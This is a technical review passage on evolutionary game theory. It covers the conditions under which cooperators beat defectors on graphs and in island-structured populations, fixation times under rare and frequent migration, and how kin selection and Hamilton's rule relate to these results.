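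3. The two replacements are equally frequent in the absence of selection, so the gain equals the loss and (k - 1)(q_CC - q_CD) = 1.

If we leave out one neighbour of each individual, a cooperator therefore has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than a defector does, whatever the overall share of cooperators.

When a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacancy, both were neighbours of the individual who died, so any help from that individual benefited both equally. The cooperator receives one more benefit b from its other k - 1 neighbours than the defector does from its own, and pays c for each of its k neighbours. Its payoff therefore exceeds the defector's by b - ck, which gives the rule.

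Under Bd, the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours. The cooperator still has one extra cooperating neighbour among the other k - 1, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, and the cooperator is worse off by ck.

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule by simulation with 100 and 500 individuals, w = 0.01 and an average of 2 to 10 neighbours, using a million runs for each estimate. The rule agreed well with the results on rings, lattices and random regular graphs, and better in the larger populations. It was less accurate on graphs where the number of neighbours varied widely and the average was high. The results suggested that b/c > k is necessary but not quite sufficient in a finite population. Under imitation, the threshold for b/c is k + 2.

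Strictly, the pair approximation is valid only on infinite trees, which have no closed loops. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, extended it to populations with two sets of links, one for playing and one for replacement. If each individual plays with h others, competes through links to g others, and has l neighbours in common between the two sets, the rule under dB becomes

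b/c > hg/l.

If everyone has four links of each kind but only two coincide, the threshold is 8 instead of 4. If none coincide, cooperators never win, because they help individuals who are no more likely than average to be cooperators.

The rule for a graph of k neighbours extends to games other than the donation game. Let R be the payoff when two individuals of the same type meet, for the type of interest, and P the payoff when two of the rival type meet. When the types meet each other, the first earns S and the rival earns T. According to Nowak and colleagues, the first type passes the head-to-head test on a large regular graph under dB if

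σR + S > T + σP, where σ = (k + 1)/(k - 1).

In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, which gives the condition for risk dominance. A higher σ gives more weight to encounters between individuals of the same type. With b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat is favoured over a strategy that always defects in a large well-mixed population only if a pair plays more than 2 rounds on average. On a graph where each individual has four neighbours, σ is 5/3 and the requirement falls to 1.2 rounds. Cooperators in the one-shot game would still lose on that graph, because b/c is 3 and would have to exceed 4.

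### Small populations

The rule b/c > k assumes that n is much larger than k. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, derived the condition for finite graphs that look the same from every node:

b/c > (n - 2)/(n/k - 2).

As n grows, this threshold approaches k. For k = 2, it is exact for the ring. Cooperators can win only if each individual's neighbours make up less than half the population. The next table shows the thresholds for 24 individuals.

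| Neighbours, k | Rule for large populations | Threshold with n = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 |
| 8 | 8 | 22 |
| 12 or more | 12 or more | none; cooperators never win |

The correction is large because every gift to a neighbour raises the population's average payoff, and in a small population the individuals who benefit are a large share of the giver's competitors.

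### A formula for any graph

Individuals in real networks usually differ in how many neighbours they have. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) derived the threshold under weak selection for every connected graph with two-way links, including graphs whose links differ in strength. Individuals joined by a stronger link count more in each other's average payoff and are more likely to replace each other.

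Their method traces ancestry backwards in time. Under dB, an individual's parent was at a neighbouring node, so a line of descent followed backwards is a random walk on the graph. Two lines coalesce when they reach the same node, which is the location of the most recent common ancestor. For two individuals i and j, the expected time until this happens, τ_ij, satisfies

τ_ij = 1 + (1/2) Σ_k (p_ik τ_kj + p_jk τ_ik),

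with τ_ij = 0 if i and j are the same individual. Here k runs over all the nodes and p_ik is the chance that a walk at i steps next to k. One equation for each pair of individuals gives a linear system that a computer can solve quickly.

Let t_1, t_2 and t_3 be the average coalescence times for individuals at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. Two individuals whose ancestral lines take longer to coalesce spend more time as different types before one type takes over. If the takeover takes an expected time T, individuals one step apart share a type for T - t_1 of it.

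Under dB, a cooperator competes for vacancies with individuals two steps away, so Allen and colleagues compare its payoff with theirs. The cooperator always pays c, and its neighbours give it b for an expected time of T - t_1. An individual two steps away pays c for a time of T - t_2 and receives b for a time of T - t_3, because its neighbours are three steps from the cooperator. Selection favours cooperation if

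-cT + b(T - t_1) > -c(T - t_2) + b(T - t_3).

T cancels, which leaves

b/c > t_2/(t_3 - t_1).

If t_3 is not greater than t_1, no benefit is large enough.

On a regular graph, the times follow from a short recurrence. Each extra step in the walk lowers the average time by 1, but adds n times the chance that the shorter walk has ended where it began. That chance is 1 for a walk of no steps, 0 for one step and 1/k for two. Hence

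t_1 = n - 1, t_2 = n - 2 and t_3 = n - 3 + n/k.

Substituting these gives (n - 2)/(n/k - 2), the condition that Taylor and colleagues found, here for every regular graph.

On a star, a walk alternates between the centre and a leaf, so a walk of three steps ends in the same way as a walk of one. This makes t_3 = t_1, and cooperation cannot win under dB, however much it benefits others. Small changes to the graph can make it possible for cooperation to win. If two stars with many leaves are joined at their centres, the threshold is 5/2. If instead the leaves of one star are linked in pairs, it is 8. If many stars, each with many leaves, have their centres fully linked, the threshold falls to 3/2 although the average number of neighbours is about 2, so the average number of neighbours is not a general lower limit on the threshold.

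Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random graphs with 100 to 150 nodes. Cooperation could win on 71 percent of them if the benefit was large enough, and every positive threshold was above its graph's average number of neighbours. Cooperation did worse as that average rose, but graphs with the same average could have very different thresholds. The formula is exact only for weak selection, but it remained highly accurate in simulations on several kinds of 100-individual networks with a fitness cost of 2.5 percent, the measured cost of a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

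### Islands joined by weak links

A population of demes can also be represented as a graph with one individual per node. For example, 24 individuals can form six islands of four, with each individual linked to its three island-mates with strength 1 and to the 20 individuals elsewhere with a much smaller strength m. Individuals then play almost entirely with island-mates, whose offspring fill nearly every vacancy on the island. If m is small enough, each island becomes all one type before an outsider's offspring next fills a vacancy there, so the rare-migration product applies. However, the dB rule now governs both stages, and each differs from its counterpart in the model of Moawad and colleagues, where migration is separate from birth and death.

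**Inside an island.** Suppose an island has i cooperators with fitness f_C and N - i defectors with fitness f_D. The cooperators gain a member if a defector dies and a cooperator fills the gap, and lose one if the reverse happens. The ratio of losses to gains is

(f_D/f_C) × [i f_C + (N - i - 1) f_D] / [(i - 1) f_C + (N - i) f_D].

The first factor is the ratio from the Moran process. The second is below 1, because the dead individual does not compete for its own place. Under weak selection, it removes a fraction 1/(N - 1) of the bias at every composition. Over the N - 1 steps of a takeover,

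ln(rho_D/rho_C) ≈ w(N - 2)[c + b/(N - 1)].

In islands of four with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, this is 0.4, compared with 0.6 in the Moran process.

As in Pires and Broom's communities, the fitness of a cooperative island counts twice. For any pair of islands of different types, cooperators enter the defector island exp(2w(b - c)) times as often as defectors enter the cooperator island. The link strength m cancels from this ratio, and its logarithm is 0.4 when b = 3.

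**Both stages together.** To take over, cooperators have to win six contests inside islands, and they gain the advantage between islands five times. The logarithm of a lone cooperator's chance of taking over divided by a lone defector's is approximately

5 × 0.4 - 6 × 0.4 = -0.4,

so cooperators narrowly lose. If b rises to 4, the advantage between islands rises to 0.6 and the disadvantage inside them to only 0.467. The sum becomes 5 × 0.6 - 6 × 0.467 = 0.2, and cooperators win. In general they win if

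b/c > (MN - 2)/(MN/(N - 1) - 2).

For six islands of four, the threshold is 22/6 ≈ 3.67, the value that Pires and Broom's model of communities gives.

This is also the threshold for a regular graph with n = MN and k = N - 1. When links between islands are very weak, only the N - 1 others on the same island matter as neighbours. The number of islands affects the threshold only through the finite-size correction.

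Allen and colleagues reached the same result by a different route. They solved the coalescence equations for any number of equal islands at any link strength and then let m go to zero. In the notation used here, their limit is

(MN - 2)(MN - M)/(M²N - 2MN + 2M),

which for six islands of four is 396/108 ≈ 3.67. The average coalescence times are t_1 = 23, t_2 = 22 and t_3 = 29, so t_2/(t_3 - t_1) is again 22/6. One derivation follows whole islands forward in time and the other follows pairs of ancestors backward, and neither uses the other's approximations.

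Cooperation is harder when islands differ in size. For two islands with very weak links, the formula of Allen and colleagues gives a threshold of 121 if each holds 12 individuals and 373 if they hold 14 and 10. If they hold 15 and 9, cooperators cannot win however large the benefit. Allen and colleagues conjecture that, for a fixed number of islands, equal sizes and vanishingly weak links always give the lowest threshold.

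### The assumption that makes the difference

In the island model, dB helps cooperators through weaker selection inside islands and through the effect of fitness on movement between them. The next table gives the weak-selection thresholds for six demes of four when these two features are varied separately, to show what each contributes.

| Effect of a deme's fitness on movement | Contest inside a deme | Threshold for b/c |
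|---|---|---|
| None | Moran process | none; cooperators never win |
| None | dB | none; cooperators never win |
| More emigrants | Moran process | none; cooperators never win |
| More emigrants | dB | 17 |
| More emigrants and fewer arrivals | Moran process | 7 |
| More emigrants and fewer arrivals | dB | 3.67 |

If fitness has no effect on movement, cooperators lose even when the contests inside demes follow dB. Weaker selection inside demes reduces their disadvantage but gives them no advantage to offset it. Cooperators can therefore win only if the payoffs from cooperation influence who spreads along the links. When residents and outsiders compete for the same vacancy, this influence is strong enough for cooperators to win even if the contest inside the deme follows the Moran process.

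Moawad and colleagues repeated the derivation of b/c > k with a whole deme at each node and got a result independent of k. On a graph of individuals under dB, the chance that a cooperator fills a vacancy depends on how many cooperators surround it, because they affect the competitors' payoffs. With demes and separate migration, a cooperator migrant's chance of taking over a defector deme is always rho_C. The number of cooperator demes then rises at a rate proportional to rho_C times the frequency of cooperator-defector links. The result is the same whether the calculation first picks the deme that receives the migrant, as in dB, or the deme that sends it, as in Bd.

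The island model also bears out the claim that the number of individuals per node is not the cause of cooperation's success. Islands of four can support cooperation if outsiders can compete for vacancies, while single individuals on a ring cannot support it under Bd.

A real population may not follow either rule exactly. *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes* (2015) describes a model by Zukewich and colleagues in which each step follows dB or Bd with fixed probabilities. On a long ring, the two rules move the edges of a cluster equally often, so their biases simply average. If a fraction d of steps follow dB, the net bias per step is proportional to

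d(b/2 - c) - (1 - d)c = db/2 - c,

and cooperators win if b/c exceeds 2/d. The threshold is 4 if half the steps follow dB and 20 if a tenth do. Cooperation does not need a pure dB rule, but the required benefit rises quickly as vacancies that neighbours compete to fill become rarer.

### Strong ties and one-way links

Individuals often have many weak ties and a few strong ones. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, studied graphs whose links differ in strength but add up to the same total at every node. They found that the effect of such a graph depends on its *effective degree*, which adjusts the number of neighbours for unequal link strengths. If all the nodes are alike, the effective degree is 1 divided by the chance that a two-step random walk returns to its starting point, and it replaces k in the finite-size condition. An individual with one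 link of strength 10 and five of strength 1 has six neighbours but an effective degree of 225/105 ≈ 2.1.

Even a fully linked population can support cooperation if everyone has a close partner. Suppose that each of 24 individuals has one partner at strength s and links of strength 1 to everyone else. By Allen and colleagues' formula, cooperators can win only if s is above about 6.9. The benefit-to-cost ratio they need is 5.9 at s = 20 and 1.55 at s = 100. It approaches 1 as s grows further, so in the limit any cooperation with a net benefit can spread. Allen and colleagues found a similar effect of tie strength in data on Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses. Networks that counted every observed association behaved like well-mixed populations, while networks that gave most weight to frequent associations could promote cooperation.

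Links may also run in one direction, and the effect depends on whether those links are for helping or for replacement. Suppose that each cooperator on a ring helps only its clockwise neighbour, at cost c, while offspring can still move either way under dB. The defector just ahead of a cluster of cooperators then receives help, while the cooperator at the back of the cluster receives none. At each edge, the cooperator's payoff is higher by b - c in one of the two contests for an empty node and lower by c in the other. The resulting bias is proportional to b - 2c, so the threshold for b/c on a long ring is still 2, even though no recipient helps its helper in return.

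If offspring can move only clockwise, there is no selection under dB, because each vacancy has just one possible parent, who fills it whatever its fitness. A cooperator therefore has exactly the neutral chance of taking over. Under Bd on the same ring, with help in both directions, the cooperator at the front still earns c less than the defector at the back, so cooperation loses. Cooperation therefore has an advantage under dB only if a vacancy has at least two potential parents.

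### Groups, changing games and changing networks

Many cooperative acts involve more than two individuals. In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) studied such games under dB, using an exact condition for rings and a pair approximation for regular graphs with at least three neighbours per node. For a large class of cooperation games, the approximation suggests that graphs promote cooperation more than well-mixed populations do. Simulation results matched the approximation on random regular graphs but differed systematically from it on graphs with many closed loops, such as lattices, where the approximation is least justified.

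The game itself can change with behaviour, as when overgrazing degrades a shared pasture. Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, gave each link its own donation game. After two neighbours cooperate, they play a game with benefit b_1 in the next step. After any other outcome, they play one with a smaller benefit b_2. The cost is c in both. On large regular graphs under dB, cooperators win if

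b_1/c > k - [(k - 1)/2] × (b_1 - b_2)/c.

With 100 neighbours, the threshold falls from 100 to 50.5 if the benefits differ by an amount equal to the cost. If the transitions instead reward one-sided defection and penalise mutual cooperation, the threshold can rise to 150.5. The transition after mutual defection has little effect on the threshold.

These transitions also allow cooperation under Bd if b_1 - b_2 is greater than 2c. Su and colleagues explain that the individuals are then effectively playing a coordination game, because two cooperators earn b_1 - c each, which is more than the b_2 that a defector earns from a cooperator. Cooperation still fails under Bd in the ordinary donation game, where defecting always gives the higher payoff.

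*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends changing games to arbitrary graphs with weighted two-way links under dB. It derives the critical b/c from coalescing random walks, as Allen and colleagues did, but tracks three lines of descent at a time as well as two. The third is needed because a payoff in a changing game depends on the types of both partners together, so comparing it with a competitor's payoff involves at least three individuals.

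*Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023) compares fixed networks with networks that switch over time, including examples with one dense and one sparse community. Switching raises a cooperator's fixation probability and tends to shorten the time until one type takes over. On a fixed network, the two communities can hold different types for a long time, whereas on a changing network cooperators spread quickly through both.

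A low threshold does not always mean a large advantage for cooperators. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns that the critical b/c is only part of the comparison between population structures. Under dB and weak selection, the logarithm of rho_C/rho_D for the whole population is

w[b(t_3 - t_1) - c t_2],

so two graphs can differ in how fast the advantage grows with b as well as in where it begins. The next table compares two populations of 100 individuals.

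| Population of 100 | Threshold for b/c | ln(rho_C/rho_D)/w at b = 4, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two stars of 50 joined at their centres | 2.54 | 2.8 |
| 25 islands of four with very weak links | 3.13 | 27.3 |

At b = 3 cooperators win on the joined stars but not on the islands. At b = 4 they win on both, but the effect of selection is about ten times as strong on the islands.

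## What happens when migration is not rare, and how long does fixation take?

When migration is rare, most of the time to fixation is spent waiting for a successful migrant, so fixation takes ten times as long if migration is ten times as rare. When migration is more frequent, demes continue to contain both mutants and residents, and a mutant's chance of fixation is no longer the product of two probabilities. Most patterns of links then weaken selection, including stars that strengthen it when migration is rare. Cooperators in the donation game still lose if every deme contributes equally to the migrants. If fitter demes contribute more, cooperators can win, but only when part of each gift stays in the giver's own family.

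### Waiting for successful migrants

Hauert, Chen and Imhof (2014), in *Fixation times in deme structured, finite populations with rare migration*, took up the question of how long fixation takes in this regime. For two equally fit types on fully linked demes, a short calculation gives the average. Let each individual migrate with probability m per generation, where a generation is N births in each deme. A type that holds i demes gains another at the rate

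Nm × i × (M - i)/(M - 1) × 1/N = m i(M - i)/(M - 1)

per generation. Each of its demes sends out Nm migrants, a fraction (M - i)/(M - 1) of them land in a deme of the other type, and each of those takes over with probability 1/N. The type loses demes at the same rate. Deme size cancels, because a larger deme sends out more migrants but each is less likely to take over its destination.

The number of demes therefore changes in the same way as the number of individuals in a neutral Moran process. Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2017), in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, give the average time that a successful neutral mutant needs there: n(n - 1) steps in a well-mixed group of n individuals and n(n - 1)(n + 1)/6 steps on a ring. With demes in place of individuals, the time to spread from one deme to all M is

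fully linked demes: (M - 1)²/(Mm) generations

ring of demes: (M² - 1)/(6m) generations.

In the six-deme example, migration counts as rare only if *m* is far below 1/12, by the condition in *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation*. The table uses *m* = 1/1000 and includes the three generations a neutral mutant takes to take over its first deme.

| Population of 24 | Average time for a successful neutral mutant |
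|---|---|
| One well-mixed group | 23 generations |
| Six fully linked demes of four | 4,170 generations |
| Six demes of four in a ring | 5,840 generations |

Any mutant has the same chance of fixation on the ring as on fully linked demes, but fixation takes 40 percent longer on the ring. With 100 demes, it takes 17 times as long.

Selection shortens fixation time only a little. With the payoffs of the six-deme example and equal sending, a type that spreads from one deme to all six takes about 3.5/m generations on average, compared with 4.2/m for a neutral type. This average is the same for cooperators and defectors, although cooperators are far less likely to spread to all six demes.

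When there are many fully linked demes, the neutral time is close to M/m, so it grows in proportion to the number of demes. *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift* notes that this is a problem for theories of language change, where each speaker corresponds to a deme. If chance alone spread a new pronunciation, and it became established in a small clique within days, it would need several hundred years to cross a modestly sized society, whereas real changes of dialect take one or two generations. The paper also finds that if the demes form clusters and the population grows by adding clusters, the time can, under certain conditions, stay finite as the number of demes grows without limit.

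### Demes that stay mixed

The rare-migration regime requires each contest within a deme to end before the next migrant arrives. In the donation game, contests end quickly because defectors always have the advantage. In a coexistence game, each type does better when it is rare, so selection pushes a deme back towards a mixture whenever one type becomes too common. The deme can become uniform only through a long series of chance events that go against selection.

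Suppose each individual earns 1 from a partner of the other type and nothing from a partner of its own type. A deme then tends towards equal numbers of the two types. To become uniform, it has to take about N/2 steps against a bias that grows from zero to w, and these biases add up to about wN/4. The time this takes therefore grows roughly in proportion to exp(wN/4). At w = 0.1, this factor is 1.1 for a deme of four, 12 for a deme of 100 and 70 billion for a deme of 1,000. In a deme of 1,000, migrants would almost always arrive while the deme was still mixed, even at very low migration rates. The population would then no longer consist of uniform demes, so rho_C × Phi_C would not give the chance of fixation.

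Coexistence need not last this long if individuals within a group interact only with their neighbours. Altrock and colleagues found that in some coexistence games on a ring of n individuals, the fixation time grows only as a power of n, even under very strong selection. One example is the two-player snowdrift game, in which one cooperator is enough to benefit both players. With b = 3 and c = 1, a large well-mixed group settles at 80 percent cooperators. Their formulas imply that on a ring under the dB rule, a cluster of two or more cooperators keeps growing until at most one or two defectors remain, and these soon disappear by chance. The cluster gains a member with probability 2/n per step, so fixation takes about n²/2 steps.

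### Does more migration speed up fixation?

For neutral types and types with a constant advantage, fixation takes less time as migration increases. Greven, Pfaffelhuber and colleagues (2014), in *The fixation time of a strongly beneficial allele in a structured population*, measured how much subdivision delays the fixation of a strongly favoured type. If migration is about as strong as selection, there is no delay to a first approximation, because successful migrants leave while the type is still rare in its original deme. With weaker migration, each step to a neighbouring deme adds up to half the time that fixation would take in a well-mixed population, and the delay reaches this maximum when demes exchange roughly one migrant per generation. On a ring of six demes the farthest deme is three steps away, so fixation takes up to two and a half times as long as in a well-mixed population. If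 migration is rarer still, the wait for each successful migrant adds a further, random delay.

In the simulations of *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* (2024), the share of mutants in the whole population rises almost exactly as it does in a well-mixed population when migration is frequent. When migration is rare, it rises in steps, with a plateau after each deme becomes all mutant.

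Coexistence games, in which selection favours whichever type is below a certain share, behave differently. *Nonmonotonic Effects of Migration in Subdivided Populations* (Lombardo, Gambassi and Dall'Asta, 2013) shows that in fully linked demes, if this selection is strong enough, the fixation time first falls and then rises as migration increases. The next table gives the results of the paper's formula for 30 demes of 100 individuals, with both types equally common at the start. A type's advantage is 0.01 times the amount by which its share falls below one half, so selection favours equal shares.

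| Migrants per deme per generation | Average fixation time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31,000 generations |
| 0.3 | 20,000 generations |
| 1 | 31,000 generations |
| 10 | 170,000 generations |
| One well-mixed group of 3,000 | 280,000 generations |

When migrants are rare, drift makes each deme uniform, and fixation then depends on migrants spreading one type through the other demes. When migrants are common, they keep every deme close to the favoured mixture. Fixation then needs a chance fluctuation across all 3,000 individuals, which is far less likely than one in a group of 100. Lombardo and colleagues also simulated individual births and deaths, and the results agreed very well with the formula. The fixation time has a minimum only if the strength of selection multiplied by the total population is above about 5.2. In this example, the product is 0.01 × 3,000 = 30.

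More migration can also delay fixation when each type does worse while it is rare, as in a coordination game. O'Fallon and Adler (2006) modelled a gene with two variants in which individuals carrying one copy of each are at a disadvantage. In every arrangement of demes they examined, the better variant took longer to fix as migration increased. One or two relatively isolated demes could cut the number of generations to fixation by 80 percent or more.

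### Frequent migration suppresses selection

Abbara and Bitbol's model of repeated growth and sampling also applies when demes exchange many migrants in every round. In this regime, a beneficial mutant that arises in a random deme has the same chance of fixation on a circulation graph as in a well-mixed population, and a lower chance on any other graph.

The proof uses a branching process, which follows the descendants of one mutant while mutants are still rare. Let s be the mutant's advantage per round, and let m_ij be the probability of migrating from deme i to deme j. Every deme restarts at the same average size, so the probabilities of migrating into each deme, including the probability of staying there, add up to 1.

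1. Rare mutants hardly compete with one another, so each one's descendants survive or die out independently of the rest.
2. After one round, a mutant in deme i has on average (1 + s)m_ij descendants in deme j. The actual number varies by chance and follows a Poisson distribution.
3. The mutant's line survives if at least one of these descendants founds a surviving line. If u_i is the chance of survival from deme i, then u_i = 1 - exp(-(1 + s) Σ_j m_ij u_j).
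4. If s is small, and much smaller than the migration probabilities, expanding this equation and averaging it over all demes gives

average of u² = 2s × average of u.

In a well-mixed population u is the same for everyone, so the equation gives u = 2s, the standard result. In general, the average of a set of squares is at least the square of the average, so the average of u is at most 2s. The average equals 2s only if u is the same in every deme, which requires each deme's outflow to equal its inflow.

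The method assumes large demes and a mutant advantage well above 1/N. A mutant line that becomes numerous then almost always takes over, so its chance of survival is also its chance of fixation.

On a star, a mutant in a leaf is α times as likely to reach fixation as one in the centre, where α is again the ratio of inward to outward migration. For six demes, the equation gives the following fixation probabilities, in multiples of 2s.

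| α | Mutant in the centre | Mutant in a leaf | Average over the six demes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1.71 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

At α = 4, the star amplifies selection when migration is rare. Abbara and Bitbol trace this effect to the leaves, where most mutants arise. Once mutants fill a leaf, it is more likely to send a mutant to the centre than to receive a resident from it, which gives a slightly beneficial type an extra advantage. If migration is frequent, mutants do not take over one deme at a time, and the effect disappears. In simulations with five demes of 1,000 individuals, the star amplified selection at a migration probability of about one in a million, for advantages near 1/1000. At higher migration probabilities, it suppressed selection even for those small advantages.

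When migration was uneven and the centre sent a migrant to a given leaf with probability 0.1 or more, unsuccessful mutants also died out sooner and successful ones took over sooner than in a well-mixed population. When migration was much rarer, both took longer than in a well-mixed population.

### Cooperators under frequent migration

The branching process does not apply to cooperators in the donation game, because a harmful type can take over only by luck and its probability of doing so is zero under this method. Moawad and colleagues therefore simulated cooperators in the same kind of growth-and-sampling model, with b = 2 and c = 1. Selection was soft, and every deme restarted with 18 individuals. Migration probabilities ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 10.

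On a ring of five demes, cooperators took over about as often under frequent migration as under rare migration, and whether more migrants moved clockwise or anticlockwise made no difference. Results were similar on a periodic lattice of nine demes. So the equality between circulation graphs seems to hold well outside the regime in which Marrec and colleagues proved it, although the evidence for cooperators is from simulations.

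The star, by contrast, suppressed selection under frequent migration at both α = 4 and α = 1/4, which raises a harmful type's chance of fixation. Cooperators still had no advantage over defectors on any of these graphs, because suppression can weaken selection against them but not reverse it.

### Large demes with strong migration

Two limiting cases allow exact calculations for games at higher migration rates. Lessard shows that in both cases the subdivided population changes as a well-mixed one would if its members played an *effective game*, with payoffs adjusted for the population structure.

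In one limit, the number of demes and the migration probabilities stay fixed while the demes become very large and the strength of selection is proportional to 1/N. Migration then evens out the demes' compositions long before selection or drift changes them much, so a single share x describes the whole population. Each payoff in the effective game is the average of the corresponding payoffs in the demes, weighted by π_i, the share of the distant future population that would descend from deme i if there were no selection.

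In the donation game, defectors in deme i earn c_i more than cooperators whatever the benefit there. In the effective game, their lead is therefore the weighted average of the costs,

Σ_i π_i c_i.

Cooperators lose under soft selection whatever the benefits. Hard selection does not help them, because all demes have the same composition, so drawing more migrants from some demes than others does not change the cooperators' share.

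The links also determine the strength of drift. The population drifts like a well-mixed one of size

N/Σ_i π_i².

The effective population size is 6N for six demes on a circulation graph, 5.4N on a star with α = 4 and 3.9N on a star with α = 1/4. Divided by 6N, these sizes give 1, 0.91 and 0.64, the same averages that the branching process gave for beneficial mutants. The star suppresses selection because it strengthens drift. It also speeds up neutral fixation. When all individuals are replaced at once, neutral fixation takes about twice the effective size in generations. For demes of 1,000, that is 12,000 generations on a circulation and about 7,700 on a star with α = 1/4.

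In repeated games, the one-third law holds again if all demes have the same payoffs, so tit-for-tat needs as many rounds as in a single large population. *Strong migration limit for games in structured populations* derives a condition for one strategy to be more common than another in the long run when individuals play both within and between such demes.

### Many small demes

The other limit has a very large number of demes of fixed size N. Adults produce many offspring, which play the game within their deme. A fraction m of the surviving offspring then move to random demes, and N offspring in each deme become the next adults. The distribution of deme compositions settles quickly for any given overall share of cooperators, although migration does not make the demes alike.

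The effective game depends on F, the chance that two offspring born in the same deme inherit their type from a single recent ancestor there, which is a measure of relatedness. Two offspring have the same parent with probability 1/N. If not, both parents were born in the deme with probability (1 - m)², and the same question then applies to them. So

F = 1/N + (1 - 1/N)(1 - m)² F, which gives F = 1/[N - (N - 1)(1 - m)²].

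Under soft selection, the cooperators' effective payoff minus that of the defectors is

(b - c)F - (b - c)F - c(1 - F) = -c(1 - F).

The first term is the gain from playing with relatives, who are of the same type. The second is the loss from competing with those relatives for places. It exactly cancels the first, so cooperators lose however large b is.

Under hard selection, a more productive deme sends out more of the migrants, so relatives compete less with one another. Lessard finds that the competition term shrinks by a factor of (1 - m)². The difference becomes

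(b - c)F[1 - (1 - m)²] - c(1 - F),

which, with the formula for F, simplifies to

F[1 - (1 - m)²](b - cN).

Cooperators win at any migration rate if b/c > N. The table shows the difference in effective payoff for demes of four with c = 1.

| Fraction that migrate, m | F | Soft selection, any b | Hard selection, b = 3 | Hard selection, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | -0.06 | -0.02 | +0.02 |
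| 0.1 | 0.64 | -0.36 | -0.12 | +0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | -0.69 | -0.23 | +0.23 |
| 1 | 0.25 | -0.75 | -0.25 | +0.25 |

More migration strengthens selection in every column but never changes its direction.

Earlier, lone migrants leaving in proportion to fitness could not make cooperators win the donation game at any b. The result differs here because different individuals play the game. In the earlier model, adults play only with other adults and no one receives its own gift. Here offspring play, and each has so many siblings that a random partner in its deme is a sibling with probability 1/N. A family of cooperators therefore gets back b/N from each gift on average, as in a public good that contributors share equally. The threshold for such a good under rare migration also approaches N as the number of demes grows. Even at m = 1, when every offspring leaves home, the threshold is N because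 siblings play with one another before they disperse.

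## Is this group selection, kin selection or both?

Cooperators can win the donation game when groups split, but biologists disagree about what to call this process. Some call it group selection because groups compete, and others call it kin selection because group members are close relatives who help one another. Both accounts give the same thresholds for the donation game. However, high relatedness does not guarantee cooperation. When migration is rare, deme members are almost identical by descent, yet cooperators lose if migrants travel alone, because relatives then also compete for places.

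### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 William Hamilton proposed that selection favours helping a relative if

Rb > c,

where R is the relatedness between the helper and the individual it helps. The reasoning behind the rule, called inclusive fitness, counts every offspring that an act adds or removes and weights each by its relatedness to the actor. Full siblings have R = 1/2, so helping one pays if b is more than 2c.

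Relatedness depends on the population used for comparison. Let q be the chance that two individuals are identical by descent, meaning that they inherited their type from the same ancestor, and let Q be the average of this chance over the whole population. In the definition that Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020) use in *The cancellation effect at the group level*,

R = (q - Q)/(1 - Q).

R is 1 for identical individuals, 0 for two individuals who are as similar as the average pair, and negative for two who are less similar. An individual's relatedness to everyone in the population, itself included, adds up to zero. In a well-mixed group of N, its relatedness to each of the others is therefore -1/(N - 1), and

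Rb - c = -[c + b/(N - 1)].

This is the defectors' lead within a deme, with a minus sign.

### Relatedness when migration is rare

Compared with the whole population, deme-mates are much more closely related. If no migrant has arrived for a long time, all members of a deme descend from one recent local ancestor. For many demes exchanging migrants at random, Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, give the approximation

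R = 1/(1 + 2Nm),

where m is the fraction of individuals that migrate each generation. With one migrant per deme every hundred generations, R is 0.98. It falls to 1/3 with one migrant per generation and to 0.05 with ten.

Hamilton's b and c have to include all the consequences of an act, and helping a relative also creates competitors for other relatives. So even when R is close to 1, cooperation can be disfavored although its direct benefit exceeds its direct cost. In the six-deme example, the direct benefit is three times the direct cost, but a lone cooperator has only a tenth of the neutral chance of fixation when demes send out equal numbers of migrants.

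### Taylor's cancellation

Peter Taylor worked out the full account in *Altruism in viscous populations* (1992) for an island model with very many demes, each with N breeding females. In the simplest version, the females reproduce asexually. Each female has many offspring, and a fraction m of them leave for distant demes. The offspring in each deme then compete for its N breeding places, and all the adults die.

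Suppose that one female gives up c offspring so that her deme-mates can have b more between them.

1. She loses c offspring of her own, to which her relatedness is 1. This contributes -c.
2. Her deme-mates gain b offspring. Two breeding females were both born in the deme with probability (1 - m)², and their relatedness is then F, the value for two offspring born in the same deme. So her relatedness to a deme-mate's offspring is R = (1 - m)²F, and this step contributes bR.
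3. The population now has b - c extra offspring. A fraction 1 - m of them stay at home, where each takes a place from another competitor. That competitor was also born there with probability 1 - m, and then its relatedness to the actor is F. This step contributes -(b - c)(1 - m)²F, which is -(b - c)R.
4. The extra offspring that leave displace only strangers, whose relatedness to the actor is zero.

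The total is

-c + bR - (b - c)R = -c(1 - R).

The benefit b cancels, and the remainder is negative at every migration rate. The table shows the terms for demes of four with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Fraction that migrate, m | R | Help to deme-mates | Added competition | Total, including the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | +2.77 | -1.85 | -0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | +1.55 | -1.03 | -0.48 |
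| 0.5 | 0.08 | +0.23 | -0.15 | -0.92 |

If b were 10, the help and the competition would both be larger, but the totals would be the same. Lower migration makes deme-mates more closely related and increases competition among their offspring to the same degree.

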